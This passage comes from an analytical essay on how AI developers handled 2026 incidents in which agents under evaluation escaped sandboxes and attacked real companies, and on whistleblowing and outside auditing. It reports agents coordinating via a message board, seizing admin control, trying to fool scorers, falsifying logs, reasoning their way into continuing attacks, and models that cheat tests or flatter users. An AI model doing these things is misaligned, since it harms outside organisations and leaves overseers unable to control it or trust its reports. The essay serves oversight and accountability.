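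OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring detected unusual activity in its research systems. A day later its staff found Hugging Face login credentials in files its agents had stored. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the intrusion. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that the public knows about such failures only because the companies chose to reveal them. That is truer of Anthropic than of OpenAI. Hugging Face had already gone public, and its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server, so OpenAI probably could not have hidden its part for long. OpenAI did come forward within a day of making the connection.

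In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had escaped from a "highly isolated environment" through a software flaw nobody had known about. In August OpenAI published a technical report with a longer history:

- **May.** Agents in training began leaving messages for one another on an internal server that supplied software. By 26 May some had used the server to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden access at around that time.
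- **27 June.** A security alert led staff to a cybersecurity evaluation whose agents were using the server in the same way. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- **5 July.** After the server failed under the load, staff found that agents had taken administrator's control of it. They took it offline, closed the flaws they knew of and restarted the evaluations on 7 July.
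- **8 July.** Agents reached the internet again. Three days later they were inside Hugging Face.

OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led it to act earlier. Its staff found a local cause, fixed it and carried on, much as NASA's engineers had with the O-rings. The managers responsible for incident response also did not realise how important the agents' messages were, although other staff had seen them in May.

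In one way OpenAI's early tolerance was riskier than NASA's, because a model, unlike an O-ring, can learn from misbehavior that goes uncorrected. OpenAI found that training had rewarded agents for probing systems outside their tasks. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face had been in training while the message board and the route to the internet were open.

The test contributed to the break-ins. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of those were probably impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

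### Anthropic's four incidents

Prompted by OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July and stopped its cyber evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents. It told the affected organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached had not noticed the incidents.

In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In the third, an internal research model broke into an unrelated company and stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic had told all three models that they had no internet access, but they did, because Anthropic and its testing contractor, Irregular, had misunderstood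 each other about the setup.

Anthropic first explained the incidents as mainly operational failures. It said the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of a simulation. It was also somewhat reassured that the newest model had stopped by itself.

On 9 September Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the record, with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers showed it the same evidence without the preceding context, it was much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic now blamed recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the models read the evidence in whatever way let them continue. The research model may also have stopped by luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

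The second explanation is less flattering to Anthropic and had more evidence behind it. In July the company had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, partly because it wanted to publish quickly. Anyone who read only the first report would have judged the models too favourably.

Anthropic found the fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, while collecting records for METR. Its first search had covered about 141,000 test runs but missed a batch that also had internet access. Preparing for an outside investigation therefore led Anthropic to find this incident before the investigators started work.

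Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents but no others as serious. This is only moderately reassuring, because a search that catches 47 per cent of incidents would still find all four about 5 per cent of the time, and Anthropic already knew about these four when it began the search.

### Meta, Google and a shared contractor

Meta disclosed far less. In a statement quoted in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026), Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given its Muse Spark model internet access, and that the model had exploited a weakness in another company's systems. Meta did not name the company. Huo called the statement "very brief and vague" in a radio interview (*Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, 2026). Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was investigating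 and would publish a full retrospective.

Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May, also during a test run by Irregular. Google confirmed this in September. Willison (2026) quotes a news report linking Irregular to similar incidents disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The Hugging Face break-in was a separate case, because OpenAI ran that test on its own systems.

When several developers use the same contractor, one weakness in its methods can affect them all. Each company might be reassured that its rivals also use Irregular, just as NASA's upper levels were reassured by earlier reviews based on the same data. Irregular said in a statement carried by Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code* that the discoveries showed the need for rigorous testing, and it promised a white paper.

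The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government tester, also had an incident when it ran a cyber challenge 122 times in late July with internet access deliberately switched on. AISI found that agents in 10 of the runs had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The attempts failed and did no known harm, according to the technical report quoted by Willison (2026) in *Incident Report*. AISI's security staff noticed the activity within three days of its start, contained it in about an hour and published an account a week later. AISI's independence did not prevent the incident, but AISI found it much faster than Anthropic had found its own.

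### The explanations and the promised corrections

Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported that configuration errors had left models from Anthropic and Meta with internet access, whereas OpenAI's agents had broken through a barrier. OpenAI's containment was therefore stronger, but its models did more to escape it.

A misconfiguration explains how a model reached the internet, but not why it then attacked strangers. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called such errors "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and asked for federal rules on testing, containment and disclosure.

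OpenAI and Anthropic promised to change the models as well as the sandboxes. OpenAI's technical report and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describe the main corrections.

| Area | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Two independent layers of network isolation for high-risk work | Stronger sandboxes, with a check before each evaluation that they are sealed |
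| Monitoring | Automated review of the models' reasoning and actions, with alerts to staff at any hour | A real-time monitor that blocks escape attempts and ends the task |
| Training | Set points at which misbehaviour requires staff to intervene | More alignment training, and repair or removal of tasks that reward cheating |
| Testing practice | Tools to halt a whole type of evaluation quickly, and clear rules on who can pause work | Rules for outside testers, including clear limits in the instructions and a check that each task is solvable |

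OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before its agents got into Hugging Face. But one of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. A second safeguard is much less useful if it can fail for the same reason as the first, as the backup O-ring in Challenger's field joint could.

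### Danger signals or accepted risks?

These were actual break-ins for the organisations affected, but they were also near misses for something worse. At Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access and downloaded private code while trying to beat a test. Agents with a different goal could have used the same access to do much more harm.

Before 20 July, OpenAI mostly treated the warnings as technical faults. Afterwards it stopped the evaluation, and by the 23rd it had reportedly shut down all work with the family of research models involved. On the 25th it halted all training and use of the main model. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and held back its riskier training for several weeks. Both companies gave up research time, whereas Mulloy waived the shuttle's launch constraint six times in a row.

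The dates of the disclosures make the companies look more careless than they were. The break-ins by Google's models and at least some of those by Anthropic's happened before OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, so they are not evidence that those developers ignored it. AISI's test, however, began four days after the announcement and still gave the models internet access. OpenAI took the danger seriously in July but did not remove it. It had to pause training again in September over its agents' conduct on government websites, and then dropped GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model exceeded its instructions.

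Anthropic's own tests suggest the same. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic called the lower rate concerning but was unsure how well the simulation predicted real behaviour. It also argued that such actions were unlikely in ordinary use and that its product safeguards would add protection.

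By that argument, a known flaw is acceptable because other defences should contain it. NASA made the same kind of argument about the O-rings. But Anthropic had tested some of those defences against the real incidents, whereas NASA had no comparably direct test of a cold joint. The cyber filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three main incidents, and the filters on Anthropic's coding product would have blocked two.

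The clearest sign of normalization of deviance at Anthropic comes from its training. The company said that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. The break-ins were a different failure, because people couldn't have grown used to something they hadn't seen. NASA took its boosters apart after each flight, while Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts.

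### Who investigated

| Investigator | Who set the subject | What the investigator could examine |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential commission on Challenger | The president | NASA's and Thiokol's records, and sworn statements from everyone involved in the launch decision |
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Its own systems, with contributions from OpenAI |
| OpenAI | OpenAI | Its own records, with the security firm CrowdStrike helping to validate key findings |
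| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI | About 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, during six days on site |
| METR at Anthropic | METR and Anthropic, by agreement | Transcripts from beyond the incidents, and staff free to share confidential information, for at least eight weeks |

The fullest outside check on any of the developers' accounts is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, conducted it. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the dates they could study and could remove any non-public information from their report. METR said that nothing important to its conclusions had been removed, except where it noted otherwise.

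METR found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and some 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had said in July that the models were trying to get the test answers, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to understand the automated scorer so that they could fool it. The difference matters because hiding the answers better would not stop a model from tampering with the evidence of how it reached them.

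The two accounts also appear to conflict on that tampering. OpenAI wrote that it had observed no attempt that altered the logs its graders and monitors see. METR found small, successful falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. Both could be true if they refer to different records. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was not part of METR's assignment.

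METR also acknowledged that it had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. It said that some of its drafting and redaction decisions were influenced by not wanting to discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, though it stood by its conclusions. The Challenger commission did not face this pressure, because it did not need NASA's goodwill to get more work.

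The developers still deserve considerable credit for what they published. *The Courtesy Regime* argues that no law required OpenAI or Anthropic to say anything, because the harm fell below the threshold in California's reporting rules. That is disputable, because one rule covers models that evade their developer's controls, and OpenAI's agents had evaded its network controls. But Anthropic's victims had not noticed the break-ins, so the company could probably have kept quiet. Instead, it published a transcript of its most embarrassing case and later corrected its own explanation in public.

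OpenAI had more prompting. Outside experts asked for more detail within days of its first statement (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*), and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, asked for the agents' complete records (Ivezic, 2026, *AI Governance Is Repeating Cybersecurity’s Mistakes*). OpenAI's technical report did not provide the complete records, but it did include the unwelcome history from May and June.

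Voluntary disclosure also distorts comparisons between companies. *The Courtesy Regime* points out that developers who report incidents look worse than those who stay silent, even though silence isn't evidence of safety. When the essay appeared in August, Google had reported nothing, although its models had already hacked three companies.

The biggest loss when a developer investigates itself is the testimony of individuals. The Challenger commission could compare Lovingood's account with Reinartz's, and ask Mulloy in public why he had not told Aldrich about the O-rings. OpenAI disclosed that staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June, but not who made that decision, what they knew or whether anyone objected. METR was there to study the agents, so it did not answer those questions either. Barkett and colleagues recommend a body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which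 investigates American air accidents independently of the airlines and the aviation regulator, and publishes its findings in full. Such a body could interview the people on call that day without an invitation from OpenAI.

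## Staff who objected: resignations, silence agreements and legal protection

Employees can sometimes tell the public what a developer's own investigation leaves out, such as who raised a concern and who dismissed it. Since 2024, some people at OpenAI and Anthropic have spoken out about safety, usually as they were leaving. Most criticised the company's priorities or culture, and very few described a particular model they thought it should have held back.

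### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made the promise. Anyone who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. The journalist Kelsey Piper published the terms in Vox on 17 May and later reported that some employees had been given only a week to sign.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the next day that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said the clause embarrassed him and he had not known about it. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to cancel equity. Executives sign many papers they have not read closely, so his signature does not prove that he knew. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel vested equity and released them from their promise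 not to criticise the company, except where the promise bound both sides.

Anthropic had used similar terms more narrowly, in some severance agreements. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged in July 2024 that using them conflicted with the company's mission. He said the company was removing the terms and that people who had signed them were free to say so.

OpenAI's agreements are the best-documented attempt to suppress criticism at a frontier developer. They do not show which warnings, if any, went unspoken. Until May 2024, a former employee who said nothing about OpenAI may have been silent because they were content or because they had signed one of these agreements.

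### The departures of 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as AI approached human ability. He refused to sign the exit agreement, although he estimated that the equity he could lose was about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. He kept the equity after OpenAI changed its policy.

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May. OpenAI had created the team to work out how to control AI systems more capable than people. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. Fortune reported that the company never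 delivered that share and repeatedly turned down the team's requests. Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about AI. Voss (2026), in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines*, describes it as an accusation that both companies put launches ahead of safety, but the letter was mostly about what employees may say, and to whom. It asked developers for four commitments:

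- no agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and no loss of vested equity because of it;
- an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation;
- a culture of open criticism, within the limits of trade secrets;
- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

"A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", a 2024 open letter signed by 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. Six of the 13 withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record and that it had an anonymous hotline.

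William Saunders, who had signed the letter under his own name, testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2024. He had spent three years at OpenAI and resigned because he lost faith that the company would make responsible decisions on its own. Most of his testimony was about the future, but he also said that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass its access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. Investigators could check this claim against the company's records, unlike most of what departing employees have said.

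### The departures of 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow down automated AI development, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). The signatories included senior researchers still working at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

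On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced on social media that he had left Anthropic. He had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, and he accused both of "gambling with our lives". He thought that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood it well but felt they had to get there first because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

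In an interview the next day, reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about what it would do later because, he said, a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or "skip steps in the oversight process". He left Anthropic after only four months, two months before any of his equity in it would have vested, though he still had equity in OpenAI.

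Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic had no plan that was clearly on track to align superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic team leader, wrote in a personal capacity that developers keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

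Anthropic's official statement defended its safeguards as among the strongest in the industry. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." paddo (2026) points out in *I Agree With Jacob* that the two men agreed about the danger but not about the remedy. Jacob Coxon thought the solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable, whereas Amodei had written the day before that slowing the pace "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

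David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports that accompany OpenAI's major launches, criticised the company in The Atlantic on 3 October, after three and a half years there. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) has the longest extracts from his article, which it took from TechCrunch. Robinson argued that OpenAI works by trial and error, finding problems after release and then improving its safeguards. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the models become more capable. He gave the Hugging Face break-in as an example.

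Robinson wanted AI companies to run "like nuclear-power plants or busy airports", with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one human error could not lead to disaster. He had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. This criticism is more specific than "broken culture", and OpenAI could answer it by hiring such people. But their experience would help only up to a point, since NASA had plenty of it in 1986.

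Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. OpenAI had done both that summer. Pusateri also listed changes to security, training, outside evaluation and monitoring, but did not address Robinson's point about who works there.

### Dismissals over confidential information

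Two days before Robinson's essay appeared, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI told CBS News that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). The company did not say what they had shared or with whom (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports*, 2026).

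This could have been retaliation against people trying to warn outsiders, or ordinary enforcement of a rule that any company with valuable secrets would have. There is no public evidence that the three had objected to anything, so it would be wrong to count them as punished dissenters. TechCrunch reported no connection with Robinson's resignation either.

The case for retaliation is stronger in an earlier dismissal at OpenAI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, wrote a memo in 2023 that called the company's security badly inadequate, and he later shared it with some board members. OpenAI gave him a formal warning, and in April 2024 it fired him for sharing a planning document with outside researchers. Aschenbrenner says the company told him the memo was a major reason it fired him instead of warning him again. OpenAI says the concerns he raised did not lead to his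 departure, and no other account is public.

### Has a developer released a model over technical objections?

The nearest documented case is OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The update did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it on 25 April. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, sometimes encouraging their anger or doubts, and the company began to withdraw it three days later.

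In a 2 May post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI admitted that it had wrongly favoured good test results over its testers' subjective impressions. Like Roger Boisjoly at Thiokol, the testers had noticed something they could not quantify. OpenAI promised to block future launches because of such impressions even when it had no good measurement of the problem, which Marshall's managers had been unwilling to do the night before Challenger's launch.

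The parallel with Challenger has limits. OpenAI did not say that any tester had recommended against the launch, and nobody thought the update could cause a catastrophe. The company could also withdraw the update within days.

In another case, Microsoft bypassed a safety board instead of consulting it and overruling its objections. Kokotajlo told the New York Times in 2024 that the company had tested a version of its Bing search engine in India with an early GPT-4 before the board, which it shared with OpenAI, had approved the test. Microsoft denied this at first and then confirmed it.

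Leaders at a frontier developer are not publicly known to have approved a release after reviewers formally recommended against it because of catastrophic risk. Staff complained about the one-week test of GPT-4o in 2024, but a member of the testing team said the team had finished the test. Robinson was better placed than almost anyone to know of an overruled recommendation, and the published extracts from his essay do not describe one. This is weak evidence that no such case exists, since former staff may still have to keep the company's internal decisions confidential.

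Sorting the objections by what happened to them gives a mixed picture.

| What happened to the objection | Clearest example | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Never raised | Robinson's ideas for changing OpenAI's staffing and culture | Good: he wrote that he and his colleagues were too busy "sprinting" to consider big changes |
| Raised and answered | Researchers' concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI then shelved | Good on the outcome, but it is unclear whether leaders resisted |
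| Raised and overruled | Leike's requests for computing power; the testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update | Good: Leike's own account and press reports for the first, OpenAI's account for the second |
| Kept from the people who decided | No clear example | Poor: outsiders would seldom hear of one |
| Punished | Aschenbrenner's dismissal, by his account | Disputed by OpenAI |

Barkett and colleagues cite the public departures of safety researchers as evidence that warnings fail to reach the people who could act on them. The departures don't fit that explanation well. Leike ran a team and argued with OpenAI's leaders directly, so they knew what he thought and chose differently. Robinson's account suggests another problem, that people under constant deadlines may never raise their objections.

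### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, was the first American state law to protect whistleblowers at frontier developers specifically. A developer may not retaliate against a covered employee, or use a contract to silence one, for reporting either of two things:

1. a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk;
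2. a breach of the law itself, which includes a large developer's failure to follow its own published safety framework.

The employee needs reasonable cause to believe this, but does not have to prove it. If the case goes to court, the employee must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer then has to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also offer an anonymous internal channel, give each person who uses it monthly updates on the investigation, and report to their directors at least quarterly.

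The second ground partly addresses the 2024 letter's complaint that most dangerous conduct was legal. But it gives more protection to someone who says that a release breaks the company's framework than to someone who says that the framework is too weak. After Anthropic loosens a rule, as it did in February 2026, an employee who reports conduct that the old rule forbade can no longer rely on this ground.

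The definitions also leave out many risks and most staff. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The harm from the flattering GPT-4o update would not qualify. The definitions cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and they exclude contractors.

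| Disclosure | Does SB 53 protect it? |
|---|---|
| A safety tester tells California's attorney general that a release breaks the developer's framework | Yes |
| The same tester tells a manager with authority to investigate | Yes |
| The same tester tells a journalist, or posts it online | No |
| The same tester gives the evidence to an independent safety organisation | No |
| A pretraining researcher tells the attorney general | Probably not, though California's general whistleblower law covers any employee who reports lawbreaking to the government |

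Nearly all the best-known objectors spoke to the public, so SB 53 would have done little for them. Coxon would probably not have qualified for protection, because of both his job and his audience. The 2024 letter asked for a protected way to raise concerns with an independent expert organisation, which SB 53 does not provide. If OpenAI's three researchers did share evidence of danger with such an organisation, the law would not have protected that disclosure, even if they were right.

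The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with colleagues from both parties in May 2025, would go further. It would cover contractors as well as employees, in every state. It would protect reports that a company had failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, even if the company had broken no law. People who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and then sue, and no employment contract could take those rights away. The bill would protect reports made to the authorities or within the company, but not to the press.

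No law of this kind helps much with an objection like Robinson's, because a company's culture is not a "specific and substantial danger". No regulator could order OpenAI to slow down based on a report that its staff were always rushing. Robinson seems to have seen this, since he called for stronger incentives for safety from outside the company and wanted a debate that went beyond particular rules.

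### The Thiokol engineers and the AI objectors

Boisjoly and his colleagues objected to one launch for one reason, the cold, and NASA could have met their objection by waiting for warmer weather. Most of the AI staff who have spoken out object to their company's direction or culture, which delaying one model would not fix. Executives can therefore easily agree with them in general while changing little. Coxon thought Anthropic's leaders already reasoned in roughly this way.

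Objections to a company's overall direction are also harder to test than objections to a single launch. Challenger's flight showed within a day that the engineers had been right to fear the joint, but a warning that racing to build AI will end in disaster may stay unresolved for years. A run of safe releases would count only slightly against it, just as 24 safe flights gave little evidence of the shuttle's true risk.

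The difference is smaller if the comparison starts before the teleconference. In October 1985 Boisjoly complained that Thiokol's managers gave the seal task force too little support, and Leike made much the same complaint about computing power. Thiokol's engineers had a better case because they could point to damaged O-rings. AI staff had little physical evidence of that kind in 2024. By the autumn of 2026 they had the break-ins as evidence, which both Marks and Robinson cited.

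At NASA, working engineers thought the shuttle was about 1,000 times more dangerous than management did. Marks describes the opposite pattern at AI developers, where "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." That is one employee's impression, and sceptics suspect that executives talk about danger partly to advertise how powerful their products are. If Marks is right, passing warnings to executives would achieve less than it could have at NASA, because the executives already believe them.

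### What resignations can show

People who resign in public are more worried than average, or more willing to give up money and attract attention, so they are not a representative sample of staff. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers. If 5 per cent of them think it is reckless, and each of those has a 20 per cent chance of quitting publicly, about ten will do so. If half of them think it is reckless, but equity and fear reduce the chance to 2 per cent, the total will also be about ten. Outsiders cannot tell from the number of resignations which of these companies they are looking at.

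Coxon and Kokotajlo both risked money by leaving as they did, which is good evidence that they were sincere, but not that they were right. Robinson hired a public relations firm, which is weak evidence either way. The most persuasive statements are those that went against the speaker's interests. Coxon had strong reason to accuse Anthropic of cutting corners on safety, but said he had not seen it do so. Hubinger and Marks had reason to defend their employer, but largely endorsed its critic.

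There is even less evidence about employees who stay. They owe their company confidentiality, many hold equity whose value depends on its reputation, and some may disagree with the critics. The July letter is useful because its 1,300 signatories still had jobs to lose. But they were also self-selected, and asking for tools to slow down the whole industry is much less risky than naming a model their own employer should not release.

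Barkett and colleagues propose that developers record every formal safety objection, answer it in writing and send it to somebody outside the chain of managers responsible for shipping the product. If Thiokol and NASA had done this, Lawrence Mulloy, Stanley Reinartz and somebody with no stake in the launch date would all have had Boisjoly's objection in writing. At an AI developer, the record would also include objections from people who never resign, and an auditor could count how many objections the company had overruled.

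## Outside evaluators, auditors and government: can they be captured?

Outsiders would need a frontier developer's internal records to count the safety objections it had overruled, and the developer mostly decides who sees those records. The organisations that test unreleased models also work largely by invitation. None of them can stop a model's release, just as NASA's old advisory panel could not stop a launch. The US government has more power, and in June 2026 it made Anthropic withdraw two models.

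### Who checks, and on whose terms

Four outside bodies come up most often in developers' safety reports. METR mainly tests how much models can do without human help. Apollo Research mainly looks for deception. The other two are government bodies, Britain's AISI and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

| Body | Who pays | Who grants access, and for how long | What it may publish | Can it stop a release? |
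|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donors; developers supply free use of their models | The developer; from days to at least eight weeks | Whatever each agreement allows | No |
| Apollo Research | Philanthropic grants at first; evaluators of this kind often take developers' fees too | The developer; reportedly three days for GPT-6 Astra | Whatever each agreement allows | No |
| AISI | British taxpayers | The developer, voluntarily; seldom more than a few weeks before launch | More than other governments' testers, but not everything | No |
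| CAISI | American taxpayers | The developer, voluntarily; a June 2026 order asks for up to 30 days for the government | Little so far | No, but other officials can use export controls |

The field is small. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimated that a few hundred people worked full-time on this kind of testing. AISI had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while METR had between 21 and 50 employees and Apollo at most 20. Most evaluators could only send a model questions and read its answers, and they seldom had more than a few weeks.

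Developers negotiate each contract separately and keep most of the terms confidential, so readers of a report can rarely tell what the evaluator had to leave out. METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 was unusual in disclosing a non-disclosure agreement and a legal review, and Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* commends it for doing so.

Public money solves only part of this problem. AISI doesn't need fees from developers, but it does need access to their models. It has tested frontier systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and its access before release dates back to a voluntary agreement at that month's Bletchley summit. A developer that AISI offended could stop giving it that access.

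### Outside tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5

In OpenAI's own simulation, based on more than 54,000 of its internal programming tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But on 28 September AISI reported that in its simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people trust and install, more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

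Both results can be right, because a model can improve at ordinary programming work and get worse in a situation the developer did not test. This is a good argument for outside testing. But AISI published its result 25 days after OpenAI released the model. OpenAI may have heard the result sooner, but customers deciding in early September whether to use Astra could not take it into account.

Irregular and Apollo also tested Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo had only three days, according to MindStudio, a software company that blogs about new models. If testers need 60 days on average to find a particular dangerous behaviour, they will find it within three days about 5 per cent of the time.

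A short test can still find a serious flaw. In April 2026 AISI's testers took about six hours to find a way round the safeguards on GPT-5.5, and the model then gave dangerous answers to every malicious request they had prepared. Digital Today reports that OpenAI changed the safeguards, but that a configuration problem prevented a final check of the fix. Hashim, in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, accepts that the new safeguards may have worked, but objects that OpenAI alone decided whether that was good enough. AISI had improved the product but had no say over its release.

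Independence also does not make a test valid. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, list assumptions behind any claim that a model is safe because it failed a dangerous task:

- the testers thought of every important way the model could do harm;
- a model that fails the practice task would also fail the real one;
- the testers got the model to do its best.

The last assumption is particularly doubtful if a model can recognise a test and underperform on purpose. AISI reviews its published results by hand and says this has caught every attempt to cheat so far, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. That is only mildly reassuring, since reviewers would not know about cheating they had missed. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish and justify their assumptions, and regulators to halt development if the justification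 is inadequate. The developer would then bear the burden of proof, as Thiokol normally did before a launch.

### From testing models to auditing companies

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company. Testers who look only at a finished product may miss a riskier model that the company keeps for internal use, such as Anthropic's "Model 2". They may also miss weak protection against theft, or a release decision that broke the company's own rules. The proposal defines four levels of assurance, based on how much confidence an audit can justify.

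| Level | Length | What auditors see | Estimated cost | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, some internal documents and the company's own statements | $300,000–600,000 | Any deliberate concealment, and gaps between documents and practice |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internal workings, test logs, decision records and staff from several departments | $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples, and sophisticated fraud |
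| 3, high | Several years | Every model, process and decision, with continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The proposal recommends level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 soon for the leading ones. Its estimate in January 2026 was that level 2 would become practical by the middle of the year, and levels 3 and 4 not before 2027. It classifies METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report as one of the first level 1 audits. METR's more recent work at Anthropic, with access to private text and staff, comes closer to level 2.

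A level 2 auditor reading decision records at NASA's Marshall center would probably have found the launch constraint on the booster's nozzle joint and Mulloy's six waivers of it. A level 1 auditor, relying on the contractor's statements, might have learned as little as NASA headquarters did.

The proposed safeguards for independence come mostly from financial auditing. Lead auditors could not own shares in the companies they audit. Audit firms would disclose their financial ties, avoid selling consulting to those companies, and make staff wait before moving between an audit firm and a company it audits. Standard contracts would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues cite the collapse of the energy company Enron, which had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting.

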